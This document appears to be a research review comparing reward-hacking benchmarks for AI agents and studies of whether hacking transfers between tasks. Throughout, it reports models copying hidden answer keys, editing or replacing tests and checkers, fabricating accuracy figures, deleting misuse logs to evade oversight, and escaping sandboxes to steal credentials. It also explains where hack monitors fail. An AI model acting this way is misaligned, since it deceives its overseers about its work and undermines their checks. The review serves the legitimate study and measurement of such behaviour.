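*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) records what agents do instead of inferring hacks from scores. It has four families of tasks: building a data pipeline, analyzing logs, making code faster, and reconstructing records from several files. Each has six steps. A grader that the agent can't access recomputes the answers. Fixed rules separately flag exploits in the log of the agent's commands, so a run with correct answers can still be flagged as an exploit.

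In one log analysis task, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte file, which takes about eight commands. It found a folder of grading data that the instructions didn't mention, and copied the answers in two commands. In a pipeline task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions, saw that the script never opened the trained model, and submitted an empty model file with invented but plausible accuracy figures.

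Thaman tested 13 models, eight of which appear in the table. The hard variants have more data, tighter limits and more hidden checks, but can be exploited in the same ways.

| Model | Standard tasks | Hard variants |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
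| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The comparison between DeepSeek's V3 and R1-Zero is the most informative because the two models share an architecture and pretraining. DeepSeek mainly used supervised fine-tuning for V3, and trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Thaman calls the difference in hack rates strong evidence that training dominated by reinforcement learning is associated with more hacking, but not a clean test, because the models' later training differed in other ways.

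The detailed figures may be unreliable. Thaman's sample sizes imply 240 scored steps and 35 chains of steps per model, or 275 cases in total. The paper reports a nonzero rate for V3 in all four families, which would require at least four flagged cases, or 1.5%, but it gives V3's overall rate as 0.6%. This discrepancy is too small to explain the gap between V3 and R1-Zero.

In the chains, later steps need the output of earlier ones. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two steps and jumped at length five. Thaman attributes the jump to step five being the first one graded by criteria the agent can't check for itself. This is plausible, but each model attempted only five chains of each length, so the average rate of 8.1% at length five is about five exploited chains across all 13 models.

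Thaman protected the environment by putting the grading data out of the agent's reach, tightening the checks and randomizing intermediate outputs. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed (83.2% versus 82.8%). The models were the same in both conditions, so most of the original exploit rate depended on how easy the environment made cheating.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) gave all 89 tasks in Terminal Bench 2.1 the same opportunity to hack by adding a folder with the solution and tests to each one. Software recorded every access to those files, so no judge was needed. The method was adapted from *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, which used it on text games. It misses all other hacks, so the rates are lower bounds. The researchers also varied the warning in the prompt.

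| Model | No warning | "Avoid hacking vulnerabilities" | "Don't access solutions or tests" | "Don't read this folder" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

(The column headings paraphrase the prompts.)

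The columns do not measure quite the same thing. A note in the folder explains what the files are for, but its printed text doesn't forbid reading them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it. This counted as a hack, though many users would find it acceptable. Accessing the files is much harder to defend in the last two columns. In one of those runs, GLM-5.2 executed the solution script and reasoned that the prompt prohibited only reading it.

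Agents given the general warning hacked more often on harder tasks. In half of the runs with a hack, the first one came in the first quarter of the run, so agents often used the planted files before running out of honest approaches.

### Wrong tests and contradictory tests

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) used 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. Agents could read and edit the visible tests. Nine problems were ambiguous because the tests rejected some correct answers or contradicted the problem statement.

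On the other 145 problems, hacks were rare. The agents hard-coded answers or changed the test files in 0.7% of attempts with Codex (running GPT-5), 2.1% with Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) and 0.7% with Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro). On the nine ambiguous problems, Codex hacked four (44%), Claude Code three (33%) and Gemini CLI two (22%). Claude Code's rate depends heavily on the definition of a hack, because it also wrote "heuristic" solutions to 20.7% of the clear problems. These worked for some inputs without solving the problem in general. Counting them as hacks raises its rate on clear problems to about 23%.

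The paper compares three ways of detecting hacks, with people reviewing the flagged cases:

- **Held-out tests.** Fourteen submissions passed the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Seven were hacks, three were heuristic solutions and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed a special case. Three other heuristic solutions passed every test.
- **File edits.** This check flagged Gemini for deleting the test script, but in every such case its solution was already correct.
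- **An LLM judge.** On the clear problems, GPT-5 made one false accusation and missed no known hack.

The judge looks best here, but the data contained only 12 hacks, the reviewers read few of the submissions that no method had flagged, and contest programs are short.

In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini changed tests to conflict with the written task, and told models to follow the task and leave the tests alone. Any program that passes must therefore violate the instructions. The "one-off" version changes one expected value, and the "conflicting" version adds a test that contradicts an existing one. The tasks came from LiveCodeBench (103) and SWE-bench (349), where a model fixes problems in real software projects.

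| GPT-5's cheating rate | LiveCodeBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|
| One-off | 2.9% | 76% |
| Conflicting | 1% | 54% |

The method, the model and the type of conflict are the same within each row, yet the rates differ enormously. The extra tools models had on SWE-bench can't explain the difference, because Gabor and colleagues point out that GPT-5's rate on the LiveCodeBench version was also about 0% with the full set of tools. The rates may differ because a contest problem specifies exactly what the answer should be, while in a large software project the tests are often the best evidence of what the developers want. A model working on such a project may therefore follow the test when it conflicts with the description.

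Prompt wording also had a large effect. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks when told to implement the specification and pass all tests, but on only 1% when told to stop and explain any flawed test. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, giving GPT-5 a way to stop and ask for human help reduced cheating from 54% to 9%.

Researchers disagree about what such a benchmark measures. Gabor and colleagues argue that many of the recorded hacks correct a wrong test, which breaks the instructions but may be what a user wants. Thaman says ImpossibleBench measures whether a model can fabricate a solution when no honest one exists, which differs from its tendency to cheat when an honest solution is available. Prompts that hint at a wrong answer raise a similar problem, since a model that adopts the hint may be seeking a reward or deferring to the user.

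The objection fits some of the methods Zhong and colleagues observed better than others. When Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, they mostly edited the tests, which could be a misguided correction. GPT-5 used more varied methods. To pass two contradictory tests, it once defined a value that counts as equal to every string, which nobody who wanted a working program would ask for. Rates for each method would be more informative than a single total.

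In a small chess experiment reported in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's Astra model that the test concerned "your ability" to play chess. A chess engine was available on the same computer, and Astra used it in all 20 games without ever disclosing this. When Hoang linked the phrase to a definition saying that the decisions must come from the model's own thinking, Astra used the engine in none of five games. The definition may have cleared up a real ambiguity, or it may have made the model more careful by drawing attention to the issue. Either way, the original 100% rate is not a stable measure of the model's willingness to cheat.

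Ambiguity probably does not explain all of the hacking. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reported that models used cheating strategies that they disavowed when asked about them. Warnings also have little effect on some tasks. On the machine-learning tasks of *BAITBENCH* (2026), which contain optional shortcuts, a prompt about valid methods lowered the hack rate by only 6 percentage points, from a base above 50%.

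BAITBENCH also shows how the definition of a hack affects comparisons between tasks. The hack rate was 82.5% on a task where the same entities appear in the training and test data, but 16.3% on one where the data contain no real signal. Agents often read the test labels on the second task, but the judges were told to count this as a hack only if the submitted solution used the leaked labels. The rate would have been higher under the rule in Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench, which counts opening the file as a hack.

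An agent's hack rate can also depend on what other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that work is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Among agents whose team had no submissions on record, 33% cheated, compared with 94% of those who had seen a teammate's accepted cheat. A benchmark that tests each agent alone could therefore greatly underestimate how often agents hack in a team.

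### Finding hacks in long runs

Cheating is harder to detect on longer tasks. Zhong and colleagues used two Claude models as monitors and gave them transcripts of successful cheating on ImpossibleBench. The monitors caught 86–89% of cases on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. In one missed case, the monitor accepted an agent's claim that it had followed a wrong test for "backward compatibility".

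Measured hack rates can differ between benchmarks only because a monitor catches a larger share of hacks on one than on the other. Suppose agents hack in 20% of attempts on each of two benchmarks, and a monitor catches 88% of hacks on the first but 50% on the second, which has more complex tasks. With no false alarms, the measured rates are 17.6% and 10%, so the second benchmark looks safer.

HackBench, which a research team at Meta released in October 2026, contains much longer records. According to *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, it has 169 runs by agents doing machine-learning research. People audited every run and marked the exact commands that make up the hack. The median run is over a million characters long. Runs average 264 commands, of which typically only one is a hack.

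Models have to identify the hacking commands, and their score is the F1,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is the share of flagged commands that really are hacks and $R$ is the share of hacks that the model flags. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 64.9 out of 100, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder with 61.5. Every other model scored below 53. If $P$ and $R$ were equal, a score of 65 would mean that the monitor misses about a third of the hacking commands and that about a third of its accusations are wrong.

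These scores do not directly measure the error in published hack rates, because a hack rate only requires deciding whether a run contains a hack, which is easier than finding the exact command. The test data are also partly artificial, since the researchers inserted hacking commands into 128 of the 169 runs and adjusted the later outputs to match. In the other 41, the agent really did hack. Still, the contrast with EvilGenie's nearly perfect judge suggests that success at detecting hacks in short programs is weak evidence of success in long research runs.

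### The newest models

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on December 1, 2026. The tracker includes a reward hacking benchmark with results for 20 models. Each model's score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times.

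| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude models and Grok come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates. But the developer doesn't reliably predict a model's rate, since Google's two models in the table are almost 55 points apart.

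The differences at the top are hard to interpret. A model that cheats every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, so a single scenario could account for the gap between Astra and the Claude models, but not for the gap between 4% and 50%.

Gray Swan's definition of cheating is broad. In one example from Faisal, an agent had to free up space in a shared cache and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The agent met the literal goal and caused harm, but it did not tamper with a test, and most of the coding benchmarks would not count this as a hack. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to prevent developers from training on them, so outsiders can't check how clearly each scenario prohibits the behavior that is counted as cheating.

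A model with a low average hack rate can still hack often in a particular situation. In Hoang's tests, Astra used the available chess engine in every game until the prompt defined "your ability", though it is unclear whether that counts as hacking. Hoang probably tested an earlier version than Gray Swan did.

### Whether models keep their rank

Within Thaman's benchmark, the 13 models rank in the same order by hack rate in all four task families, apart from ties. This suggests that the tendency to hack is a stable property of a model, but the rankings agree more closely than one would expect from about 60 scored steps per family. The tasks also all come from one designer and share the same tools and rules for flagging exploits.

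On Kernel-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest hack rate of three models and GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest. Their positions were swapped on ALE-Bench. The ALE-Bench figures are too uncertain to establish a true reversal, but they don't support a stable order either.

Roth and colleagues made a more direct comparison by running four of their five models on two other benchmarks. On ImpossibleBench, all four hacked 78–100% of the impossible tasks. On EvilGenie, none hacked more than 2% of 100 samples, which is too few hacks to rank them at all. GLM-5.2 hacked most often of the four on Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench and least often on ImpossibleBench. (The high ImpossibleBench rates do not show that models have become worse since 2025, because a change of prompt alone moved GPT-5 from 1% to 92%.)

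Claude 3.7 Sonnet hacked more than later Claude models on ImpossibleBench, EvilGenie and the Reward Hacking Benchmark. Comparisons between one developer's older and newer models may therefore carry over from one benchmark to another better than comparisons between developers, though this is a single example.

Broader claims about which models and tasks produce the most hacking also depend on the benchmark:

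| Benchmark | More capable models | Harder or longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Reward Hacking Benchmark | No clear pattern: the two with the highest success rates had hack rates of 0% and 11.8% | More hacking |
| Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench | | More hacking |
| ImpossibleBench, SWE-bench tasks | Generally more hacking | Less hacking |
| EvilGenie | Less hacking among Anthropic's reasoning models | |
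| SpecBench | Smaller gap | Larger gap |

The benchmarks' designs may explain much of this disagreement. No honest solution can pass ImpossibleBench's tests, so greater skill can only help a model get around them. If the original task was hard, a model also has to do more work before it can cheat. SpecBench's hidden tests require a complete program, so greater skill narrows the gap. Longer programs have more features that may fail to work together.

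## Whether hacking learned on one task appears on others

A released model may cheat on a benchmark because the benchmark makes cheating easy, or because the model learned to cheat during earlier training on other tasks. Researchers can study the effect of earlier training by rewarding a model for hacking on some tasks and then measuring its hack rate on tasks it has not seen. Whether a model's hacking transfers to new tasks is a separate question from whether a research finding does, such as whether ensembles that help on TL;DR also help on XSum. Evidence on one question may be of little use in answering the other.

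### From flattery to code

In *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks*, Nishimura-Gasparian, Dunn and colleagues (2024) ran what they describe as the first study of this question, mainly with GPT-3.5 Turbo. They built eight sets of tasks, four for training and four for testing, in which a dishonest or harmful choice earns the higher score. In the training sets, the model could score higher by agreeing with a person's opinion, confirming a person's factual error, describing a scene as people wrongly believed it to be, or picking the answer that a grader had openly assigned the most points. Two of the test sets offered approval or reward for unethical acts. In the third, the model could choose useless code that passed a faulty test. In the fourth, it acted as an email assistant and could hide a complaint about itself.

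The researchers trained the model by expert iteration. In each round, the model wrote five answers to each prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring one. After 15 rounds, hacking on the four test sets had risen 2.6-fold on average, but the increase varied widely by task, from 1 percentage point for the email assistant to 19 points for code selection.

The model reasoned in a scratchpad that was not scored. After training, it wrote there more often about what the user believed and how its answer would be evaluated. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues suggest that training reinforced this reasoning because it increased reward on several training sets, and that the reasoning then led to hacks on other tasks.

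In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 500 of its own answers that agreed with a user's opinion. Hacking rose on every set except code selection and the email assistant, which they considered the least similar to the training task. This suggests that hacking spreads more easily between similar tasks. But code selection had shown the largest increase after expert iteration on all four training sets, so similarity to a single task can't fully explain the results.

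Between half and all of the training prompts in these experiments were hackable, a far larger share than in most real training. The hacks were also easy enough that a model might choose them by accident. In related experiments, even fine-tuning on helpful and honest answers raised the hack rate in most settings, possibly because fine-tuning weakened the model's safeguards or taught it how to answer such questions. Some of the 2.6-fold increase could have the same cause.

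In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that reward hacking transferred between chat and code in both directions. Training a policy to game unit tests raised its rate of sycophancy (giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees) from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training on sycophancy raised its rate of gaming tests from 4.2% to 28.3%. But they also rewarded the policy for evading a detector that was learning to recognize hacks. The policy may have learned a more general skill than an ordinary policy would, so these figures probably don't apply to standard RLHF.

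*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models on more varied material, short conversations in which an assistant games the scoring of harmless tasks, many of them unrelated to computers. The models then hacked more on unseen tasks, including more realistic tasks and tasks with more serious hacks. Some of the models also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to scoring, which researchers call emergent misalignment. As *Countdown-Code* points out, most of the training examples were deliberate demonstrations of hacking. The experiment therefore does not show how often ordinary training would teach a model to hack.

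A 2026 experiment with GPT-4.1 tested whether hacking spreads to tasks with higher stakes. It used 8,993 model-written tasks that varied in how much harm a hack would cause and whether anyone was checking for hacks. In one task, a drone surveys a burned warehouse and earns a point for every hot spot in its images. The drone can create hot spots with its welding torch, then delete the torch's entries from the log that a program checks for misuse.

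Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on hacks that caused only minor harm raised its hack rate from 28% to 78% on tasks where hacking caused serious harm. Fine-tuning only on tasks without oversight raised the rate from 23% to 50% on tasks where the model had to evade oversight. However, all the prompts came from the same process and had a similar structure, including an explanation of how the score was computed, so the results are better evidence of transfer to greater harm than of transfer to a different kind of task.

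### A few bad examples in Countdown-Code

Hacks can slip into training data even though developers don't normally train models on them deliberately. *Countdown-Code* tested the effect of such hacks with a game in which the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model received a file containing the problem and a file containing a program that checks the answer, and it returned edited versions of both. The proxy reward depended on whether the returned checker accepted the answer, while true quality depended on whether the expression solved the original problem. An attempt counted as a hack if it passed the checker without solving the original problem.

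The researchers first applied reinforcement learning directly to eight open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Only Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. They then added a common preliminary step, supervised fine-tuning on solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept the 15,599 solutions that passed the checker, but about 1.2% of these passed because o4-mini cheated.

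After fine-tuning on data that included cheating examples, followed by reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, which had not hacked before, reached hack rates above 96%. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero. When the researchers removed the cheating examples (fewer than 200) before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, its hack rate stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning. This is strong evidence that those examples caused the hacking.

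The share of hacks in the dataset may matter more than their number. With 100 hacks among 2,000 examples, Llama-3.2-3B eventually hacked about 80% of the time, although it had stayed below 20% with nearly twice as many hacks in the larger dataset.

The examples also influenced which hack the models learned. Qwen2.5-7B almost always replaced the checker with one that accepts any answer, a hack o4-mini had sometimes used. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone, changed the problem instead. When asked to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, it wrote an expression equal to 175 and changed the target to 175.

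The researchers then tested three of the trained models on two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and LeetCode, and showed the models up to three of the tests for each problem. The hack rate is the share of solutions passing these visible tests that a GPT-5-nano monitor judged to be hacks.

| Model | HumanEval, earlier | HumanEval, after all training | LeetCode, after all training |
|---|---|---|---|
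| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% (before any training) | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% (before any training) | 38% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3% (after fine-tuning only) | 17% | 10% |

On HumanEval, the models wrote programs that returned the values the visible tests expected, whereas in training they had replaced the checker. One program that should have found a number's largest divisor returned 1, with a comment that this was to make the test pass. The researchers conclude that the models had learned a general tendency to exploit the reward rather than a particular trick.

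This is plausible, but the HumanEval prompt closely resembled the training prompt. Both gave the model a solution file and a test file, told it to edit them so that the test passes, and said that only a passing test would earn a reward. The models may have learned to hack whenever they see this format. Testing them on the same problems with an ordinary prompt would show how much the format matters.

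The rates also depend on how often a model succeeds honestly, because the denominator includes only solutions that pass the visible tests. A model with 48 honest passes and 2 hacks has a hack rate of 4%. If training reduced its honest passes to 18 and left the hacks unchanged, the rate would rise to 10%. Honest passes would have to fall to about 3 for the rate to reach 41% this way, so the large increases on HumanEval almost certainly reflect more hacking.

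### When the base model looks like the task

*Investigating reward hacking*, by the nonprofit AI research group EleutherAI, compares transfer in different model families. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable checker. Some checkers accept any program that contains a certain comment, and others compute the expected answers from inputs that the submitted program can alter. The researchers fine-tuned models on 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13.

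After fine-tuning, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and Qwen 3 32B, from Alibaba, were about equally able to exploit the checker, each succeeding in about 35% of cases when told to look for exploits. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS-20B still exploited it in about 25% of cases, but Qwen 3 32B did so in less than 5%.

A difference between models can easily be mistaken for an effect of the task. Suppose one group fine-tunes GPT-OSS on coding exploits and measures a 25% hack rate on new ones, while another fine-tunes Qwen 3 on exploits in chat and measures 4%. The choice of model could explain the entire gap, because Qwen 3 also stayed below 5% on code. The two results therefore don't show that hacking spreads in code but not in chat.

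Researchers would have to train each model on each task to separate the effect of the model from that of the task. Testing one model on both tasks would not be enough, because a model may be prone to hacking on only one of them. Results from one model also can't safely be generalized to its family, since Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B behaved very differently on Countdown. The QuALITY rerun left the effect of the model unclear because it changed the prompts as well as the model.

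The results for Qwen 3 also depend on the training method. EleutherAI tried many versions of reinforcement learning on the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models and saw very little hacking unless the prompt asked for it. In *Countdown-Code*, Qwen3-8B likewise didn't learn to hack from reinforcement learning alone, and it seldom hacked on HumanEval after fine-tuning alone. After fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, it hacked almost constantly on Countdown and in 17% of its passing solutions on HumanEval. Qwen 3 can therefore learn to hack, but testing the two training stages separately would not have shown this.

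### Transfer after fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning can teach a model a hack that it would never have found, because the model imitates whatever the examples contain. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen hacks that the model tries on its own.

A few examples can make such a difference because GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used on Countdown, can reinforce only the hacks it samples. It samples a group of attempts at each problem (eight in this case) and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If a model hacks once in 10,000 attempts, only about 8 of every 10,000 groups will contain a hack. If fine-tuning raises its hack rate to 1.2%, the share found in the data, about 920 will. GRPO still won't reinforce a hack in a group where every honest attempt also succeeds, because no attempt is above average. Hacking should therefore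 spread faster on problems the model can't yet solve.

It is hard to say whether expert iteration or imitation of synthetic answers produces more transfer. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that hacking on other tasks increased 2.6-fold after expert iteration and 1.3- to 2-fold after imitation. But they compared the expert iteration results with the same model before training, and the imitation results with the better of two baselines. The data also differed, since the imitation examples included prompts on which honesty earned the highest score.

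Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, used reinforcement learning alone to train GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, on varied coding tasks with exploitable rewards. Both models learned to hack, and the training also made them hack more often in unfamiliar environments. This transfer was uneven, and in some new environments the models tried one exploit and gave up. The researchers think the models had mostly learned a collection of tricks and a mild inclination to use them.

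Neither model showed emergent misalignment after reinforcement learning, although both did after supervised fine-tuning on insecure code. The choice of base model alone therefore can't explain the difference. Because the training data also differed, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

Other experiments with reinforcement learning did produce some emergent misalignment. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that had learned to hack coding tasks also committed sabotage and cooperated with malicious users. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment with open models and got consistent hacking but inconsistent misalignment.

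Both groups had first trained their models on documents describing the hacks, whereas Redwood had not. These documents may have affected the models' tendency to hack as well as their knowledge of the exploits. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, reports preliminary evidence that documents discussing Claude's tendency to hack can raise or lower its hacking, even if they contain no demonstrations.

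### Pursuing whatever the grader rewards

A model that has learned specific tricks should hack mainly on tasks where those tricks work, while one that has learned to work out what a grader rewards could hack on a much wider range of tasks. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tried to measure this second tendency, which they call reward-seeking. It differs from reward hacking because a reward-seeking model may behave well when it believes the grader rewards good behavior. A model can also hack without reasoning about what the grader rewards, for example by skipping difficult tests out of habit.

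Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward a certain feature $f$ of code, such as a compact way of building lists, while the developer prefers the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. They then measured

$$\text{grader gap} = P(f \mid \text{grader prefers } f) - P(f \mid \text{developer prefers } f).$$

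If the first copy uses the feature 90% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 70 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model that ignores both preferences has a gap of zero. Because the grader's and developer's preferences are always opposite, a model that just uses whatever feature became familiar in training should also have a gap near zero.

Researchers applied the method to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and developers, stayed close to zero. The late checkpoint's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one test, it could finish a coding task only by breaking a promise not to use a certain tool.

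Højmark and colleagues also tested Redwood's two reward hackers. Hacking training raised GPT-OSS-120B's average grader gap on list-building from 33 to 86 points. It changed the gap far less for Kimi K2.5, in which Redwood also thought hacking was less deeply ingrained. Training on hackable tasks can make a model more responsive to graders in general, but the size of the effect differs greatly between models.

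A larger experiment at Anthropic found the same dependence on a visible reward. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model about the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the trained model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key. It also gave advice on building biological weapons when it seemed that a grader would reward it. Before this training, the model never carried out unauthorized attacks. But the trained model appeared aligned in tests with no clear grader or where misbehavior wouldn't earn a high reward.

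These results make it important to check whether a transfer test mentions a reward. The tasks for GPT-4.1 explained how the score was computed, and the HumanEval prompt said that only a passing test would be rewarded. Tests like these may produce much more transfer than a request such as summarizing a Reddit post. The sycophancy results from Beigi and colleagues suggest that hacking can also spread without a visible grader, but their training method was unusual.

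Some evidence from a model's internal activations also suggests that hacks on different tasks share a common basis. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) found directions in the activations of Qwen3.5-27B that distinguish reasoning about hacks from reasoning that rejects them. The directions came from coding tasks, but adjusting the activations along them also reduced hacking on natural-language tasks. However, the adjustment might work simply by making the model more careful in general, and the result doesn't show that learning to hack on one task would cause hacking on the other.

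### What this means for comparing tasks

Even strong transfer of hacking between tasks would not make research findings from one task apply to others. If a policy trained to game unit tests becomes more sycophantic, we learn something about that policy, but we still don't know at what KL divergence the quality of chat replies peaks, or whether an ensemble of reward models would move the peak.

Transfer makes it harder to attribute a released model's hack rate to the benchmark used to measure it. Suppose a model hacks on 40% of tasks in one benchmark and 10% in another. The first benchmark may be easier to exploit, or its tasks may more closely resemble those on which the developer accidentally rewarded hacking. Using the same model for both benchmarks doesn't show which explanation is right, because earlier training can affect the two hack rates unequally. After training on Countdown, for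 example, Qwen2.5-7B hacked in 38% of its passing solutions on HumanEval and 14% of those on LeetCode.

Training against hacking can also carry over to other tasks. *Countdown-Code* subtracted reward when Qwen2.5-7B tampered with the files. With the largest penalty, the model's hack rate fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode, although the penalty had applied only to Countdown problems. A model may therefore have a low hack rate on an easily exploited benchmark because of its training on other tasks.
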